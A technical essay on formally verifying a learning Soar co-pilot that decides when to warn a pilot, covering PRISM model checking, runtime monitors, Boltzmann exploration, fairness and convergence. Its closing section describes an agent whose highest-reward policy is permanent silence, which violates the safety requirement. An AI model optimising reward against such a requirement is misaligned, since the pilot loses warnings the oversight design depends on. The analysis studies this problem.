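Ganeriwala and colleagues trained the agent with a pilot scripted to prefer warnings for errors of 9 or more, where level 2 begins. In each learning trial, the agent faced a random error and received +1 if its decision matched the script and −1 if it didn't. They tried the Boltzmann policy at high and low temperatures, and simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. In the testing trials, the error increased step by step until it reached the safety threshold. They then ran the trained agent in the X-Plane flight simulator.

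The script provides better feedback than a real pilot would, because it covers silences as well as alerts. A pilot who only accepts or rejects alerts gives no feedback when the agent wrongly stays silent. An agent that has learned to stay silent at some level could therefore do so indefinitely, unless it occasionally issues a warning to explore.

Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but they do not report the number of learning or testing trials, or how often the agent made the wrong choice. They also omit the temperatures, the learning rate and any comparison between the selection policies. The results consist of a picture of the display, charts of the learned scores for the three sensors, and a description of both.

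Some of these results conflict. In the paper's table of preferences, the pilot wants GPS warnings at level 1 but not at level 2, lidar warnings at both levels, and no IMU warnings at either.

The display shows a "Warn Low" score of 0.95 for the IMU, which Ganeriwala and colleagues interpret as confidence in alerting at lower error levels. The score for lidar is −1.00. If "low" means level 1, both scores have the wrong sign, because according to the table the pilot wants this warning for lidar but not for the IMU. Swapping the two sensor labels would remove both conflicts, but nothing in the paper suggests that the labels were swapped.

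The scripted pilot does not match the table either. For a pilot who wants warnings from level 2 upwards, the table should show "do not warn" at level 1 and "warn" at level 2 for every sensor. Only two of the six entries, lidar at level 2 and the IMU at level 1, match this. The lidar score of −1.00 fits the script, but the IMU score of 0.95 fits neither the script nor the table. The table may describe a different set of trials, or "low" may not mean level 1. Until somebody resolves these conflicts, the scores are poor evidence that the agent learned what its pilot wanted.

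We also cannot tell from the scores how often the agent would warn, because that depends on the temperature, which is not reported. At Soar's default temperature, even scores of 1 for warning and −1 for silence give a warning probability of only 0.52.

None of this contradicts the proofs about the contracts, which fix the agent's behaviour only in the normal and safety-critical ranges.

### Verification after learning

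The 2025 paper proves properties of the architecture and tests the learning agent in simulation, but it does not report a proof that the trained Soar agent satisfies its contract. If symbolic preferences determine the choice in the normal and safety-critical ranges, as they do in the toy agent, one proof covers all values of the weights, though someone would still have to check the actual rules.

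Davis makes the strongest claim about verification with learning. She says the team added a function that learns the pilot's preferred threshold for an early warning, then proved the earlier co-pilot's requirements again. She does not specify whether the proof covers one learned threshold or every threshold the agent could learn.

A model checker could consider every possible value of the threshold if the designer left its initial value open and forbade it to change. Passing this check would establish the first condition for surviving learning, which concerns frozen weights. Passing a second check, in which the threshold may change at every step, would establish the second condition. If either check found a threshold so high that the agent missed a safety-critical error, the designer would have to limit what the agent can learn.

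The team has published several related papers. Soar's *Publications*, the project's bibliography, includes these three:

- *Assuring Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous System*, by Narayan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, from the 2023 SysCon conference;
- *Systems Engineering With Architecture Modeling, Formal Verification, and Human Interactions for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Agent*, by Ganeriwala, Narayan and colleagues, from the journal *Systems Engineering* in 2025;
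- *Compositional Reasoning over System Architectures with Integrated Cognitive Models*, by Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues, from SysCon 2026.

The titles show that the team kept working on learning, formal verification and contracts, but the bibliography does not establish that any of these papers verifies the agent after learning, let alone for every weight setting.

Other projects have put contracts around neural networks, which may have no readable rules to check. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* presents an assume-guarantee approach for systems that use deep neural networks to interpret images. It notes that these networks usually learn from labelled data without any formal or informal requirements.

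One way to deal with an unverified network is to monitor it during operation. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes an aircraft taxiing system that uses a neural network. His team verified the architecture with AGREE and added several kinds of safety monitor. Cofer reports that the system stayed safe despite defects in the network. The Soar co-pilot could use a similar monitor to force an alert in the safety-critical range, but a monitor that only checks for alerts would not help when the pilot fails to answer.

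NASA, which funded the co-pilot work, still considers the assurance of learned components an open problem. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on how to assure that such components are correct and harmless. The grant that paid for the 2025 co-pilot also helped fund this review.

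## Probabilities that must be recomputed when the weights change

Property 3 requires a warning with probability at least 0.95 at level 2. The nondeterministic model is not enough to determine whether this property holds. That depends on the weights, so changing them can reverse the answer.

### From frozen weights to a Markov chain

With frozen weights, the agent's selection policy and a probabilistic model of the environment combine into a Markov chain.

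Suppose, again with invented figures, that the error's chances of going from level 2 to safety-critical are the same as in the earlier example.

| Error now | Operator | Normal next | Level 1 next | Level 2 next | Safety-critical next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | warn | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Level 1 | stay silent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Level 2 | warn | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Level 2 | stay silent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

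Suppose also that the agent warns with probability 0.98 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 1, where its weights are still 0. From level 2, the error becomes safety-critical with probability 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.104, falls to level 1 with probability 0.494 and stays at level 2 with probability 0.402. From level 1, it returns to normal with probability 0.5, rises to level 2 with probability 0.3 and stays at level 1 with probability 0.2.

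A designer might want to limit the escalation risk, the probability that an error now at level 2 becomes safety-critical before it returns to normal. Let x₂ be this probability and x₁ the same probability starting from level 1. They satisfy two equations:

x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂ = 0.104 + 0.494x₁ + 0.402x₂

The first gives x₁ = 0.375x₂, and substituting this into the second gives x₂ = 0.252.

A probabilistic model checker solves equations like these for chains with many thousands of states, often by iteration. It starts with 0 for every unknown and repeatedly updates the unknowns by recalculating the right-hand sides. Here x₂ goes through 0.104, 0.146 and 0.178 as it approaches 0.252. The nth value is the probability that the error becomes safety-critical within n readings. The calculation has to stop at some point, so the result has a small numerical error.

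PRISM accepts requirements in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. The designer writes a limit of 0.3 on the escalation risk as P≤0.3(¬normal U safety-critical), where U means "until". If the designer leaves the agent's choices open, the risk ranges from 0.21 to 0.75 depending on the policy, so the rules alone do not guarantee the limit.

The result also depends on the probabilities assumed for the environment. If a warned error at level 2 became safety-critical with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, and stayed at level 2 correspondingly less often, the risk would be 0.33 with the same weights. Such probabilities are hard to obtain when they depend on how people react. In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2018) use reinforcement learning to obtain models of human behaviour, based for example on experiments in a virtual environment, and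 translate them into Markov decision processes. In *Abstraction of Analytical Models from Cognitive Models of Human Control*, Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues (2015) warn that models taken directly from limited or unreliable human data may overfit and generalise poorly, so they derive their formal models from cognitive models instead.

### From Soar to PRISM

The aviation team's translator for nuXmv produces models without probabilities. A newer framework translates Soar into PRISM. Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues presented it in *Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models* at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium in May 2026 (NFM 2026, *Schedule*).

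The work is part of MATRICS (*Modeling and Analysis Toolkit for Realizable Intrinsic Cognitive Security*), a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to its project page, MATRICS studies how human cognition and mixed-reality systems interact. An attacker could, for example, overwhelm a user with false alarms. The "cognitive models" in the paper's title may therefore represent human users rather than a co-pilot. It is unclear from the public listings how the framework treats numeric preferences or whether it covers an agent that is still learning.

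Soar's decision procedure does determine what a faithful translation needs. The symbolic steps become conditions, as in nuXmv, but a choice between the remaining candidates needs probabilities. For the alerting agent at level 2, the PRISM commands could look like this:

```
const double p2;   // probability of warning at level 2

[] choosing & error=2 ->
       p2     : (warn'=true)  & (choosing'=false)
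     + (1-p2) : (warn'=false) & (choosing'=false);

[] !choosing & error=2 & warn ->
       0.1 : (error'=3) & (choosing'=true)
     + 0.5 : (error'=1) & (choosing'=true)
     + 0.4 : (choosing'=true);
```

The first command describes the agent's choice, and the second describes the environment's response to a warning. The translator needs the current weights, the temperature and the selection policy to compute `p2`, because the rules do not contain its value. The translator also has to follow Soar's actual behaviour where the code and the documentation disagree, as they do about softmax. An impasse needs its own state, as it did in nuXmv, because otherwise the model may have no next move, a deadlock that PRISM's manual warns users to look out for.

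This model holds the weights constant. If the designer made them part of the state, the chain would describe the agent as it learns. But if each update can move a weight up or down, one weight can have up to 2²⁰ values (over a million) after 20 updates. The designer would have to round the weights or limit the number of updates, and would also need probabilities for the pilot's replies.

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes an earlier translator from agent programs to PRISM. The translator creates a variable for each belief and each plan, and alternates between updating beliefs and updating plans. One query is for the maximum probability that the agent ever executes "go left" and "go right" at the same time. The translation takes tens of milliseconds on a laptop, not including model checking.

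### One rejected warning

Property 3 concerns a single choice, so checking it for given weights takes only the selection formula. With two candidates, the Boltzmann policy gives

P(warn) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

where d is the Q-value for warning minus the Q-value for silence. The property therefore holds if d is at least T ln(0.95 / 0.05) = T ln 19, or about 2.94T.

Suppose the Q-values at level 2 are 0.95 for warning and −1.00 for silence, so the gap d is 1.95. Both values are scores from the 2025 co-pilot's display, where they belonged to different sensors. At temperature 1 the agent warns with probability about 0.88, and the property fails. At temperature 0.5 the probability is about 0.98 and the required gap is 1.47, so the property holds.

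Now the pilot rejects a warning. This example uses a discount factor of 0 to keep the arithmetic simple, so each weight estimates only the pilot's immediate reaction. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight for warning changes by 0.3 × (−1 − 0.95) = −0.585. The table shows the effect of one and two rejections at temperature 0.5, with the weights at level 1 still at 0.

| | Weight for warning | Gap | P(warn) at level 2 | Escalation risk |
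|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.980 | 0.252 |
| After one rejection | 0.365 | 1.365 | 0.939 | 0.272 |
| After two rejections | −0.045 | 0.956 | 0.871 | 0.304 |

Property 3 fails after one update. The limit of 0.3 on the escalation risk still holds then, but fails after the second.

With Soar's default discount factor of 0.9, the effect of the first rejection would depend on the agent's next choice. If it warned again at level 2, the weight would fall only to about 0.62 and the property would still hold, but if it stayed silent, the weight would fall to about 0.10 and the property would fail.

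Property 3 also fails at the start of learning, when all weights are 0 and the agent warns with probability 0.5. To avoid this, the designer could train the agent before deployment and consider only the weights it can reach afterwards. With the settings above, this training takes at least eight updates, for example four approved warnings and four rejected silences.

If the pilot never comments on silence and silence earns a reward of 0, approved warnings alone cannot teach this agent to satisfy property 3 at temperature 0.5. They raise the weight for warning towards 1, but the weight for silence stays at 0. The gap between the weights therefore never exceeds 1, and the probability of warning never exceeds 0.88.

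Under the epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1, one rejection does not change the chain in the example, because warning still ranks above silence. Only nine chains are possible across all weight settings, because warning can rank above, below or equal to silence at each of the two middle levels. The designer can check all nine in advance. For n states with two candidates each, however, there are 3ⁿ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for n = 20.

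### Checking again after each update

The most direct response is to repeat the check whenever the weights change. For property 3, this means comparing the gap with 1.47. For the escalation risk, the model checker solves the equations again with the new probabilities.

The designer could save the old weights before each update and restore them if the new ones fail the check. Every weight setting in use would then satisfy property 3, provided the starting weights do and each check finishes before the agent's next choice. If a check is slow, the agent would have to wait or keep using the old weights until it finishes.

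This can prevent the agent from learning what the pilot wants. With weights of 0.95 and −1.00, the check would cancel the update after either a rejected warning or an approved silence. The approved silence would raise the weight for silence to −0.4 and reduce the gap to 1.35. Either update would reduce even the largest possible gap from 2 to 1.4, so the check would always cancel it. The agent could therefore never learn from a pilot who dislikes warnings at level 2, because the requirement would always override the pilot's preference.

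There is a less obvious problem with requirements that cover several steps. Each check calculates the risk as if the weights were about to stay fixed, but the agent may update them before the error has either become safety-critical or returned to normal. Consider two weight settings:

| Setting | P(warn) at level 1 | P(warn) at level 2 | Escalation risk if frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.295 |
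| B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.294 |

Both settings stay within the limit of 0.3. But if learning kept switching between them, so that B applied whenever the error was at level 1 and A whenever it was at level 2, the agent would use the lower probability of warning at both levels, and the risk would be 0.38. Learning is unlikely to switch in this pattern, but, as with the corridor robot, checks of frozen settings cannot rule it out.

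### Solving for the weights in advance

Parametric model checking replaces the agent's choice probabilities with symbols and solves the equations once. Let p be the probability of warning at level 2 and q the probability at level 1. For the toy environment, the escalation risk from level 2 is

x₂ = (12 − 8p) / (16 − 2p + 2q + 3pq).

With p = 0.98 and q = 0.5 this gives 0.252, as before. The designer can find all values of p and q that keep the risk at or below 0.3, then convert them into weights. For two candidates under the Boltzmann policy, a probability p requires a gap of T ln(p / (1 − p)).

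| P(warn) at level 1 | Lowest acceptable P(warn) at level 2 | Required gap at level 2, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.68 |

After an update, the agent only has to insert the new probabilities into the formula. This is much faster than building and solving the chain again, and the result shows how close the requirement is to failing.

The gap in the top row also solves the switching problem. The risk is highest when the agent never warns at level 1, so a gap of at least 1.79 at level 2 keeps the risk below the limit whatever the weights at level 1 are. The weights can change between readings, as long as the gap at level 2 never falls below 1.79. If the weights were frozen, an agent that reliably warns at level 1 would need a gap of only 0.68 at level 2.

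The main drawback is that the formula can grow exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities. The denominator has four terms with two unknowns, and can have up to 2²⁰ terms with 20 states that each have their own unknown. A state with three candidates needs two unknowns, and the conversion must consider more than one gap. If one weight applies to several states, as the monster rule's weight does in the maze, the probabilities in those states cannot vary independently, and some combinations in the acceptable region may correspond to no weight setting.

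The conversion also applies to only one selection policy and temperature. If Soar lowers the temperature as the agent runs, the required gaps shrink too. The softmax policy can reduce a candidate's probability to exactly 0, which removes moves from the chain. The general formula may not be valid in those cases, so they need a separate check.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

The designer can also use an interval Markov chain, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The model checker then calculates the lowest and highest risk that these limits allow. PRISM has supported such models since version 4.8, released in July 2023. The highest risk remains a valid upper bound if the agent learns during a run, because the calculation allows the probabilities to change within their limits at every step.

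Suppose the gap at level 2 stays at or above 1.47 and nothing is known about the weights at level 1. The agent then warns at level 2 with probability between 0.95 and 1. At the next reading, an error at level 2 becomes safety-critical with probability between 0.1 and 0.11, falls to level 1 with probability between 0.485 and 0.5, and stays at level 2 with probability between 0.4 and 0.405. An error at level 1 rises to level 2 with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The escalation risk is between 0.21 and 0.31, so property 3 alone does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit of 0.3.

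To use this method, the designer needs to know how far the weights can move. With a discount factor of 0, all weights stay between −1 and 1, so one update changes a weight by at most 2α, which is 0.6 at a learning rate of 0.3. The gap of 1.95 is 0.478 above what property 3 requires, so the property is not guaranteed to hold after even one update. At a learning rate of 0.03, each update moves a weight by at most 0.06, and the property is guaranteed to hold for seven more updates. The designer could therefore recheck after every seventh update instead of after each one.

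The lower rate lets the agent go longer between checks but not learn more between them, because the total movement it can safely make is still 0.478. The agent also learns ten times more slowly, and needs about 23 consistent replies instead of two to cover half the distance to a new value.

Without further limits on the weights, the ranges become nearly useless. If both weights can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the probability of warning at temperature 0.5 lies between 0.018 and 0.982. The escalation risk then lies between 0.22 and 0.74, only slightly narrower than the range of 0.21 to 0.75 for the model without weights. A guarantee for an agent that learns indefinitely therefore needs a permanent restriction on its weights.

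To keep the gap open, the designer has to limit the learned weights themselves, for example by blocking any update that would take the gap below the required value. Adding a hand-written numeric preference of 3 for warning at level 2 does not work, because Soar compares the reward with the whole Q-value, including the hand-written part. If the pilot rejects every warning, the learned weight falls towards −4, and the total falls towards −1, just as it would without the hand-written preference.

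Interval chains can also be too pessimistic. They normally let each transition probability vary independently, although one weight may affect many of them. The highest computed risk may then come from a combination of probabilities that no weight setting can produce. This doesn't happen in the toy chain, but it becomes more likely when rules apply to many states. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it may lead the designer to reject an agent that meets the requirement.

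### Model checking learned policies directly

A neural network has no separate weight for each state and operator, so converting a requirement into limits on individual weights is much harder. A model checker can still evaluate the policy as a whole. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, starts at the initial state, gets an action from the network, and adds the possible next states to the chain. It repeats this for each new state and never builds parts of the environment that the policy cannot reach. Storm then calculates the probability of the event on the finished chain.

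*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses COOL-MC to show how changing a policy can undo a guarantee. A large language model writes all the weights of a small network from a description of the task, and can then revise them in two ways. In dataset repair, it receives states in which the network's action is not optimal. In model-checking repair, it receives the calculated probability and examples of the network's decisions.

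One task involves a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with a 10-unit fuel tank. The taxi must complete two jobs, and until then it must never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. In one of six runs, the first network satisfied this requirement with probability 1. It chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states in the dataset, so the language model revised it. The new network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. One round of model-checking repair brought the probability back to 1.

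This is possible because accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never visits under the policy. Hundreds of wrong actions in those states have no effect, but one wrong action on the taxi's route can break the requirement. Gross also found two networks that chose optimally in only 39% of the states but completed both jobs with probability 1. A designer who judged an update by average accuracy would have accepted the harmful repair.

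The deterministic policies in this experiment always take the action with the highest output, so a small change in the weights can switch an action and move the probability from 1 to 0. Under a Boltzmann policy, the probabilities change gradually, as they did after the rejected warning. A Boltzmann agent needs a method that covers policies that choose at random, as Gross's earlier work with Spieker does.

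A verified network may also fail if the task changes. Gross took six networks that were written for two jobs and completed both with probability 1, then checked them on three jobs. Four also completed the third job with probability 1, but the other two never completed it. The faults in those two were in states that come after the second job, which the original check did not reach because it ended there.

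When the network chooses an unavailable action, COOL-MC's check substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so the result applies to the deployed agent only if that agent does the same. A Soar agent would instead remove prohibited operators before comparing the Q-values, so a designer checking one would have to reproduce that procedure in the model.

The results come from small examples, with at most 16,496 states and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Because the language model wrote the weights, the results do not show how often reinforcement learning breaks a requirement that held before. Gross suggests applying the same repair to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The language model would edit a few weights when a policy fails, and Storm would check the result. But the method doesn't guarantee a successful repair within the permitted number of rounds, so an agent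 in operation would need a safe way to act while it waits.

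## Whether the agent still reaches its goal while it learns

The nondeterministic model is enough to prove properties 1 and 2, but not property 4, the eventual warning at level 2, because the model includes a run in which the agent stays silent forever. Liveness is harder to prove than safety because a safety property holds if no permitted choice does harm, while a liveness property requires the agent to eventually make a useful choice, and the weights rather than the rules determine that choice.

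The earlier rule against a third silence in a row forces the agent to satisfy property 4. Designers can't always write such a rule. For example, a robot may need to make hundreds of decisions to reach its goal, and nobody may know in advance which ones. In such cases, designers can rely on the agent's exploration instead.

### Fairness

A fairness assumption, which rules out runs like the endless silence, can be weak or strong. Under weak fairness, if a choice is available at every decision from some point on, the agent must keep taking it. Under strong fairness, the agent must also keep taking a choice that is only sometimes available, as long as it always becomes available again.

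Weak fairness is enough for property 4, because *warn* is available at every reading while the error stays at level 2. The corridor robot needs strong fairness. Suppose it can stand at positions 1, 2 and 3, with an exit beyond each end, and it paces between 2 and 3 forever. Walking right at position 3 would get it out, but that choice is available only at every other decision, so the run is weakly fair but not strongly fair.

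An assumption does not change what the agent does, so the designer has to show that the real agent is fair. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, need nearly the same condition for a different purpose. Their agents must take each action infinitely often in every state they visit infinitely often. They prove this with an extended form of the Borel-Cantelli lemma, because the ordinary lemma requires independent choices and each choice a learning agent makes can change the weights behind the next. The extended lemma uses the probability of choosing an operator at each visit to a state, given everything that has happened so far. With probability 1, the agent chooses the operator infinitely often if these probabilities add up to infinity, and only finitely many times if their sum is finite.

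### From bounded weights to a certain arrival

A fixed minimum probability for every candidate would make the sum infinite. The Boltzmann policy provides one if the Q-values are bounded.

Suppose all rewards lie between −R and R, each state-operator pair has its own weight, and the agent makes one-step updates with a learning rate of at most 1. Let B = R / (1 − γ). If the weights start between −B and B, they stay there by the same averaging argument that gave the alerting agent its bound of 10 (the case R = 1 and γ = 0.9), because no target exceeds R + γB = B in absolute value. Soar's default treatment of gaps preserves the bound. After a gap of g decisions the target is at most

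R × (1 + γ + … + γ^g) + γ^(g+1) × B,

which is B again.

An operator's worst case is a Q-value of −B when all the other candidates are at B. With n candidates and a fixed temperature T, the Boltzmann policy therefore selects each candidate with probability at least

p = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(2B / T)).

Now take a model with finitely many states in which some route leads from every state to the goal. Let L be the number of decisions on the longest of the shortest routes, and let e be the smallest nonzero probability in the environment's responses. From any state, the agent follows the shortest route with probability at least (p × e)^L. Learning may change the weights at every step along the way, but it can't push any selection probability below p. If the agent misses the goal, it is in some other state from which the same minimum applies. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after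 j stretches of L decisions is therefore at most

(1 − (p × e)^L)^j,

which approaches 0 as j grows. The agent reaches the goal with probability 1, even while it is learning.

The designer can check on the nondeterministic model, without any weights, that the goal stays reachable. This result carries over to the agent because every candidate keeps a positive probability, although claims that some run exists do not always carry over. It also holds behind a shield if the actions the shield allows still lead to the goal. The check can fail, for example, when a rule disables level 2 warnings for the rest of the flight after ten rejections, because exploration cannot bring them back.

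For property 4, a single decision is enough, so L and e are both 1. If level 2 persists, the agent warns with probability 1.

### How long "eventually" can take

With R = 1, a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and two candidates, the minimum is 1 / (1 + e²⁰), or about 2 in a billion. At one reading per second, an agent that stayed at this minimum would take about 15 years on average to warn. For a two-hour flight spent entirely at level 2, the bound guarantees only a 0.0015% chance of a warning.

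| Temperature | Guaranteed P(warn) per reading | Average wait at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 3 readings |
| 5 | 0.018 | 56 readings |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 485 million readings |
| 0.5 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ readings |

At Soar's default temperature of 25, the guarantee is useful only because the weights hardly influence the choice. The epsilon-greedy policy does better. At ε = 0.1, its minimum selection probability is 0.05, so the average wait is at most 20 readings, and this holds without a bound on the Q-values.

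The alerting agent is unlikely to come close to the worst case. Suppose the error stays at level 2 whatever the agent does, and the pilot approves every silence and rejects every warning. The two operators then lead to the same future and differ only in their immediate rewards, so their true Q-values differ by 2. At temperature 1, an agent with those values warns on about 12% of readings.

Some agents will take much longer to learn those values, because the weight for warning changes only when the agent warns. An agent that starts with both weights at 0 has about a 1.6% chance of staying silent for the first 100 readings. If it does, its weight for silence is then about 9.5 while its weight for warning is still 0, so its chance of warning is about 1 in 13,500 per reading. That chance falls further if the agent stays silent.

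Goals that take several decisions can be much harder to reach. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent must make ten low-rated choices in a row, each with probability 0.05, and any other choice sends it back to the start. Each attempt succeeds with probability of about 10⁻¹³. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) warns that under both policies, exploration time may grow exponentially with the number of states.

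### Greedy selection and cooling

A greedy agent always takes the operator with the highest Q-value, so it has no minimum probability of choosing each operator. With the same pilot, an approved silence soon raises the weight for silence above the weight for warning. Every further silence at level 2 increases the weight for silence, and the agent never warns again. The 2012 version of Soar's softmax can get stuck in the same way.

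Many designers want the agent to explore at first and become greedy later. Whether it stays fair depends on how fast it cools. Suppose the temperature at decision t is c / ln t, and the Q-values of two candidates differ by a constant d. Then exp(d / T) = t^(d/c), so the agent chooses the lower-rated operator with probability

1 / (1 + t^(d/c)).

The sum of 1/t^x over all t is infinite if x is at most 1 and finite if x is greater. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the agent therefore keeps trying the lower-rated operator forever if c ≥ d, and stops at some point if c < d. The difference d can be as large as 2B, so the safe condition is

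c ≥ 2R / (1 − γ),

which is 20 for the alerting agent. This is extremely slow. With c = 20, the temperature doesn't fall to 1 until decision e²⁰, after about 485 million decisions. Faster cooling can end the warnings quite early. If the Q-values differ by 2 and c is 1, the probability of warning at reading t is about 1/t². After 1,000 readings, the chance that the agent ever warns again is about 0.1%.

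If reaching the goal takes L decisions, the small probabilities multiply, so the same argument requires c to be L times as large. Singh and colleagues avoid this by lowering the temperature separately in each state. They set it to C / ln n, where n is the number of visits to that state and C is the current difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. With two candidates, the lower-rated one then has a probability of exactly 1/(n + 1). An agent that prefers silence would still give about seven warnings between its thousandth and its millionth reading at level 2. For epsilon-greedy, they calculate ε by dividing a constant below 1 by n.

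These schedules also affect how much reward the agent earns while it learns. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves bounds on how fast Boltzmann Q-learning with logarithmic cooling learns and how much reward it loses in the process. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) proposes a near-optimal schedule for a simpler learning problem, but the schedule depends on quantities the learner usually doesn't know at the start.

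Soar offers neither logarithmic cooling nor separate schedules for each state. Its automatic reduction is either exponential or linear, according to the Soar command reference. Both are too fast. Suppose ε starts at 0.1 and Soar multiplies it by 0.99 at every decision. An agent that prefers silence then gives an average of only five warnings ever, because 0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 5. Linear reduction takes ε to 0. A designer who wants both cooling and fairness has to set the temperature or ε from outside Soar.

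Rounding can also remove the minimum probability. The 2012 Soar kernel computes the Boltzmann formula in double-precision arithmetic, which rounds exp(−x) to 0 when x exceeds about 745. With Q-values 20 apart, this happens at temperatures below about 0.027. An operator that should have a tiny chance of being selected may then have no chance at all.

### Weights that escape the bound

The bound B requires one weight per state-operator pair. Suppose instead that one rule gives silence a weight whenever the error is at level 2, and another gives it a separate weight whenever the aircraft is landing. A long period at level 2 before landing can bring the first weight close to 10. A long period at level 1 during landing can then bring the second close to 10 as well. When the error reaches level 2 during landing, both rules apply and the Q-value for silence is close to 20.

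The effect can also spread to other operators. If this silence follows another operator, that operator's target is as high as 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, which can push its weights above 10. These weights may still settle, but the averaging argument no longer bounds them, so it no longer gives a minimum probability.

Substates break the bound in a different way. With *hrl-discount* off, the undiscounted rewards for an operator that always takes three decisions can push its weights towards 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. At temperature 1, the minimum selection probability with two candidates then falls from 2 in a billion to about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. If substates can be arbitrarily long, the weights are unbounded. Switching *hrl-discount* on restores the bound. Its default is disputed, but the release notes reproduced in Softpedia's *What's new in Soar 9.3.2* state that the developers switched it off to improve performance.

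Soar's experimental delta-bar-delta mode also needs care, because it adjusts each rule's learning rate separately and the code in Soar's *reinforcement_learning.cpp File Reference* (2012) does not cap that rate at 1. At a rate of 1.5, a weight of −10 with a target of 10 would overshoot to 20.

None of these problems affects the minimum for epsilon-greedy, which depends only on ε and the number of candidates.

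### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A different body of theory asks whether the Q-values settle at the right numbers. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gave a rigorous proof for Q-learning. In the version that Singh and colleagues state, the environment is a finite Markov decision process, the agent stores each Q-value separately, and it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each state-action pair must also satisfy two conditions:

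- their sum is infinite, so that the agent can correct an initial error of any size;
- the sum of their squares is finite, so that the effect of random variation dies out.

A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update satisfies both. Under these conditions, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the Q-values of the best policy, even if the agent behaves randomly throughout.

Sarsa learns the value of what the agent does, so it converges to those same values only if the agent also becomes greedy in the limit. Singh and colleagues prove this convergence for policies that explore forever but ever more rarely, such as those with the cooling schedules above. They also cover epsilon-greedy with a constant ε, where Sarsa converges to the best policy for an agent that has to keep exploring. This may differ from the best policy for an agent that can stop exploring. In their three-state example, an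 agent that never explores should take the first action, worth 75.8, instead of the second, worth 74.9. If it explores half the time, the second action becomes slightly better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because the first leads towards a state where a random choice loses a lot of reward.

These results for Sarsa do not cover the Boltzmann policy at a fixed temperature, because that policy's probabilities depend on the size of the Q-values and not only on their order. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example with only two Q-values in which Sarsa with this policy never converges. The reachability result above still applies in this case, because it requires only that the weights stay bounded, not that they converge.

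Soar's defaults do not meet the conditions either. Its learning rate stays at 0.3, so the sum of the squared learning rates is infinite. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) shows that the estimates then keep oscillating around a mean that differs from the correct value by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. Averaging the estimates over time doesn't remove this difference. For the alerting agent, property 3 could keep switching between true and false however long it trains.

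The 2012 kernel also has two modes that lower the learning rate. After n updates of a rule, one uses 1/(n + 1), which satisfies both conditions, and the other uses 1/(ln(n + 1) + 1), which falls too slowly for its squares to have a finite sum. But with the first mode, after 1,000 updates, a reply from a new pilot moves the weight only a thousandth of the way to its target. Singh and colleagues likewise note that agents that keep exploring while their learning rate falls to zero learn nothing, in the limit, from what they discover.

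### Shared weights and GQ(λ)

The theorems that assume each Q-value is stored separately don't apply when rules share weights across states. Q-learning can then diverge, with each update raising the target for the next. According to *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, earlier work showed that Sarsa with shared weights converges to a region, though not necessarily to a point.

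Soar offers Hamid Maei's GQ(λ) for this situation. The method uses a second set of weights to correct the direction of each update. The Soar command page recommends it over Sarsa and Q-learning when several weights apply at once and the task needs long sequences of actions. The page also recommends a learning rate of about 0.01 for the second set. The default is 1, so users who switch to GQ(λ) also need to lower this rate.

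Soar's manual says that GQ(λ) increases the likelihood of convergence. The command page makes the stronger claim that convergence "should be guaranteed for stable environments", which excludes environments where a pilot's preferences change.

If the weights converge, they stay within some finite range during that run. A Boltzmann agent at a fixed temperature then still reaches, with probability 1, a goal that stays reachable. But the designer doesn't know the range beforehand, so they can't state a minimum probability in a safety case.

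### High reward without the goal

Even perfect convergence guarantees only that the agent learns the policy with the highest reward. For a pilot who dislikes warnings at level 2, that policy is permanent silence, which violates property 4. An agent that follows one of Singh and colleagues' exploration schedules converges to this policy and still satisfies property 4 with probability 1, but only because exploration produces warnings that the agent values less than silence. The warnings stop if the designer switches off exploration once the weights have settled, as one might before deployment.

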